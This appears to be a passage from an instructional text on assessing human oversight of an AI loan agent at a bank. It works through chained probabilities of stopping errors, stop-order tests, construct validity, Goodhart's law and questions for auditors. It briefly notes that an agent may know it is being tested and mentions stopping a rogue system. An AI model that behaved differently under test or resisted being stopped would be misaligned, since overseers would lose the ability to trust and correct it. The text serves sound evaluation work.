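*P*(stopped) = *P*(noticed) × *P*(acted on, if noticed) × *P*(in time, if acted on) × *P*(obeyed, if in time)

In the bank's first test with planted errors, officers stopped 49 out of 100. Suppose the bank then redesigns the screen to show each payslip next to the income figure, and tests again. Officers now notice 80% of harmful errors and act on 90% of those. The command arrives in time in 95% of these cases, and the agent then obeys in 99%. The share of errors stopped is

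0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.677, or about 68%

The calculation also shows where an improvement would help most.

| Change | Harmful errors stopped |
|---|---|
| No change | 67.7% |
| The agent always obeys | 68.4% |
| Every command arrives in time | 71.3% |
| Officers act on every error they notice | 75.2% |
| Officers notice 95% of errors | 80.4% |
| Officers notice every error | 84.6% |

Perfect obedience would add less than one percentage point, so the bank should spend its money on helping officers notice errors. But as in the first test, even if officers noticed every error, the bank would still fall short of the claimed 90%. If all four steps were equally reliable, each would have to work 97.4% of the time to reach 90%.

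Averaging the four percentages would hide the problem, because the average is 91% and a careless assessor could report that the bank had met its 90% target. If officers stopped reading and noticed only 10% of errors, the average would still be 73.5%, even though they would stop only about 8% of errors. The final result can never be better than the weakest step, so an assessor should always report the weakest step alongside it.

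The result also depends on how well the assessor knows each percentage. If the 80% came from 100 planted files, the true rate could easily lie between 71% and 87%. The share of errors stopped would then be between 60% and 73%, even if the other three percentages were exact.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the success rates of successive steps is valid if each rate is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Rates measured separately, under different conditions, can give the wrong answer. Suppose the engineer's 99% came from stopping an agent that was working normally, but the faults that officers notice also tend to overload the agent. If only 70% of stop orders work in those cases, officers stop 48% of harmful errors, not 68%.

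Dependence between steps can also make a chain slightly more reliable than separate tests suggest. Suppose half the files arrive on quiet days, when officers notice 95% of errors and act on 99% of those. The rest arrive on busy days, when the figures are 65% and 81%. Multiplying the averages, 80% and 90%, suggests that officers notice and act on 72% of errors. The correct figure is 73%, because officers notice fewer errors on busy days, so the lower rate of acting applies to fewer of the errors they notice.

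Backups work in the opposite way, as Colgan and colleagues argued about the ways to stop a rogue system. If two officers check every file and each notices 80% of errors, together they notice 96%, but only if their misses are independent.

The safest approach is to follow the same planted files from beginning to end and count the errors that officers stop. The assessor then needs the separate percentages only to find the weak step. The board should also know how many sound files officers returned and how much harm the missed errors would do, which the count doesn't show. Missing one large loan may matter more than missing ten small ones.

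### Whether the tests measure control

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A planted-error test could lack it if, for example, the bank makes its planted files from last year's applications and leaves the old dates on them. Officers may then learn to spot the dates, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding errors.

The assessor can check for this by hiding the payslip in some of the planted files. Without the payslip, nobody can find the error, so officers should return these files no more often than sound ones. If they still return 60% of them, they are recognising the files by some other clue. The assessor can also check whether the scores predict anything outside the test. Officers who catch more planted errors should later have fewer decisions overturned on appeal, if they handle similar files.

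A valid result may not apply to a new setting or a new version of the model. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. Renewal could be quicker after a minor update, but the developer shouldn't decide what counts as minor, because a small change to the model's instructions can have a large effect on whether it stops. The bank could decide in advance which tests each change requires.

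| What changes | What the bank tests again |
|---|---|
| The supplier's model | Steering, stopping and planted errors |
| The officer's screen | Planted errors and the time officers take to act |
| The stop procedure | Stopping, including the letter queue and sub-agents |
| Staff or workload | Planted errors, and whether people can use their authority |
| The kinds of applicant | Steering and planted errors |

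### When the measures disagree

Measures from different disciplines may give different pictures of control even when all of them are valid. Suppose the bank's agent halts every time it is ordered to, its officers have a causal responsibility of 0.11, and they stop 68% of planted errors. Averaging the three figures would be meaningless because they have different units and measure different things. The assessor should match each measure to the claim it is relevant to. The agent's halting record is evidence about the manager's claim, and the share of planted errors stopped is evidence about the officer's. The causal responsibility score isn't evidence about either claim, but it may help explain why officers miss errors.

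If two measures of the same thing disagree, the assessor should look for the cause. Suppose the bank's log shows that officers opened the payslip in 96% of files, yet they noticed only 60% of the planted errors. The screen may open the payslip automatically, in which case the log doesn't show whether the officer read it.

Some disagreements arise because one discipline has left something out. Tsamados and colleagues distinguish control over performance, such as correcting a system that malfunctions, from control over social and legal risks. They criticise the traditional approach to supervising automation for favouring technical performance. If a bank measured only accuracy and stopping times, its agent could pass every test while discriminating against some applicants.

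### When a measure becomes a target

Measures can also change the behaviour they are meant to track. Suppose the bank's board worries that officers have too little influence, and orders each of them to reverse 5% of the agent's recommendations. In 1,000 files, ten recommendations are wrong and a good officer finds eight of them. To reach the quota of 50, the officer has to reverse another 42 that were right. This adds 42 bad decisions, but it raises the officer's causal responsibility from about 0.1 to 0.37 (if half the reversals go each way). A board that looked only at this score would think oversight had improved.

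Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. It also affects scales. Porter and colleagues report criticism that levels of autonomy have encouraged the car industry to keep striving for higher levels. A low level can also appeal to a company, which can call its system "just" a Level 1 or 2 to make it look safe.

The bank can reduce the distortion by reporting measures in pairs. An officer who reverses sound recommendations to meet a quota will catch as many planted errors as before but raise more false alarms, so the bank can see the problem by comparing the two figures. The bank should also avoid tying bonuses to either figure.

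### The loan case, assessed

After the first round of tests, the bank corrects the payslip reading and redesigns the officer's screen. It appoints a lending manager and a deputy, and changes the stop procedure to hold the letters first. An assessor then tests the three control claims again.

| Control claim | First assessment | Second assessment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the manager names a debt limit, the effective limit is within one point of it for at least 95 of every 100 applications, and refusals for other reasons change by no more than one point | Wrong for all weekly-paid applicants, who are one in eight | Within one point for 294 of 300 applications; other refusals changed by 0.4 points | Supported |
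| The manager or deputy can stop all new recommendations and queued letters within a minute of deciding to, in at least 99 of every 100 attempts during working hours | Nobody had the authority, and three letters left the queue after the halt | 300 successful halts on 300 applications, the slowest taking 48 seconds | Supported for the agent, less certain for the people |
| Officers stop at least 90 of every 100 errors that the documents reveal, before the letter goes out | 49 of 100 | 68 of 100 | Not supported |

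The steering claim failed the first assessment because at most 87.5% of applications could have had the right limit. The second result comfortably supports the claim, since six misses in 300 are compatible with a true success rate of about 96% or more.

The 300 halts are strong evidence about the agent but weaker evidence about the people. Only two people gave the orders, and after 150 halts each they could log in and find the button without thinking. Someone who has not touched the button for six months might take longer than a minute. The bank should therefore add a few unannounced drills, spread over the year.

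The officers' claim that they stop 90% of errors is false by a wide margin. They stopped 68 out of 100, so the true rate is probably between 58% and 76%. If one file in 100 is faulty, an officer who handles 60 files a day sees three faulty ones in a five-day week and misses about one of them. At a 90% rate, the officer would miss about one every three weeks.

The assessor can now tell the board that the manager can set the agent's debt limit and stop the agent during working hours, but that the bank cannot rely on an officer's signature to catch the agent's errors. The board could have a second officer judge every recommended refusal without seeing the first officer's decision, or reduce the number of files per officer and test again. It could also accept one missed error per officer a week, but it would then have to withdraw the 90% claim and stop telling applicants or regulators that an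 officer reliably checks each decision.

A more accurate agent would mean fewer wrong letters, but it wouldn't make the officers' claim true. If the supplier halved the error rate, each officer would miss about one error every two weeks but would still stop only 68% of errors. The board may reasonably care more about the number of wrong letters, but the assessor should report the officers' catch rate separately because it matters most when the agent suddenly gets worse.

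The limits of these verdicts belong on the same page as the verdicts. The verdicts no longer apply once the supplier changes the model, and they don't cover nights or weekends, when nobody has the authority to stop the agent. They also don't cover faults that nobody could find from the documents, such as a model that underestimates seasonal workers at every bank that uses it.

### Questions for someone else's assessment

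A reviewer who receives a finished assessment can learn a lot by asking the assessor these questions.

- **When did you write the control claims?** They should be older than the results.
- **How many trials did you run, and which did you leave out?** A report of 300 successful halts means much less if the assessor discarded 20 failures as "setup problems".
- **Who knew that it was a test?** This includes the officers, the manager and the agent.
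- **What score would a broken system have got?** If an officer with no access to the documents could have passed, the test did not measure oversight.
- **Did you follow the same cases through every step?** If not, ask for the conditions at each step and look for faults that could affect several steps at once.
- **What was the worst result?** Look for it in the summary. If the summary gives only an average or an overall grade, ask for the figures behind it.
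- **What has changed since the tests?** Ask for the dates of the last changes to the model, the screen, the staff and the workload.
- **Who benefits from a good score?** An officer's bonus, a supplier's contract or a manager's promotion may depend on it.
- **What did people do after a failed test?** Ask to see one failure, the repair that followed and the new test. If there were no failures at all, ask how hard anyone tried to cause one.
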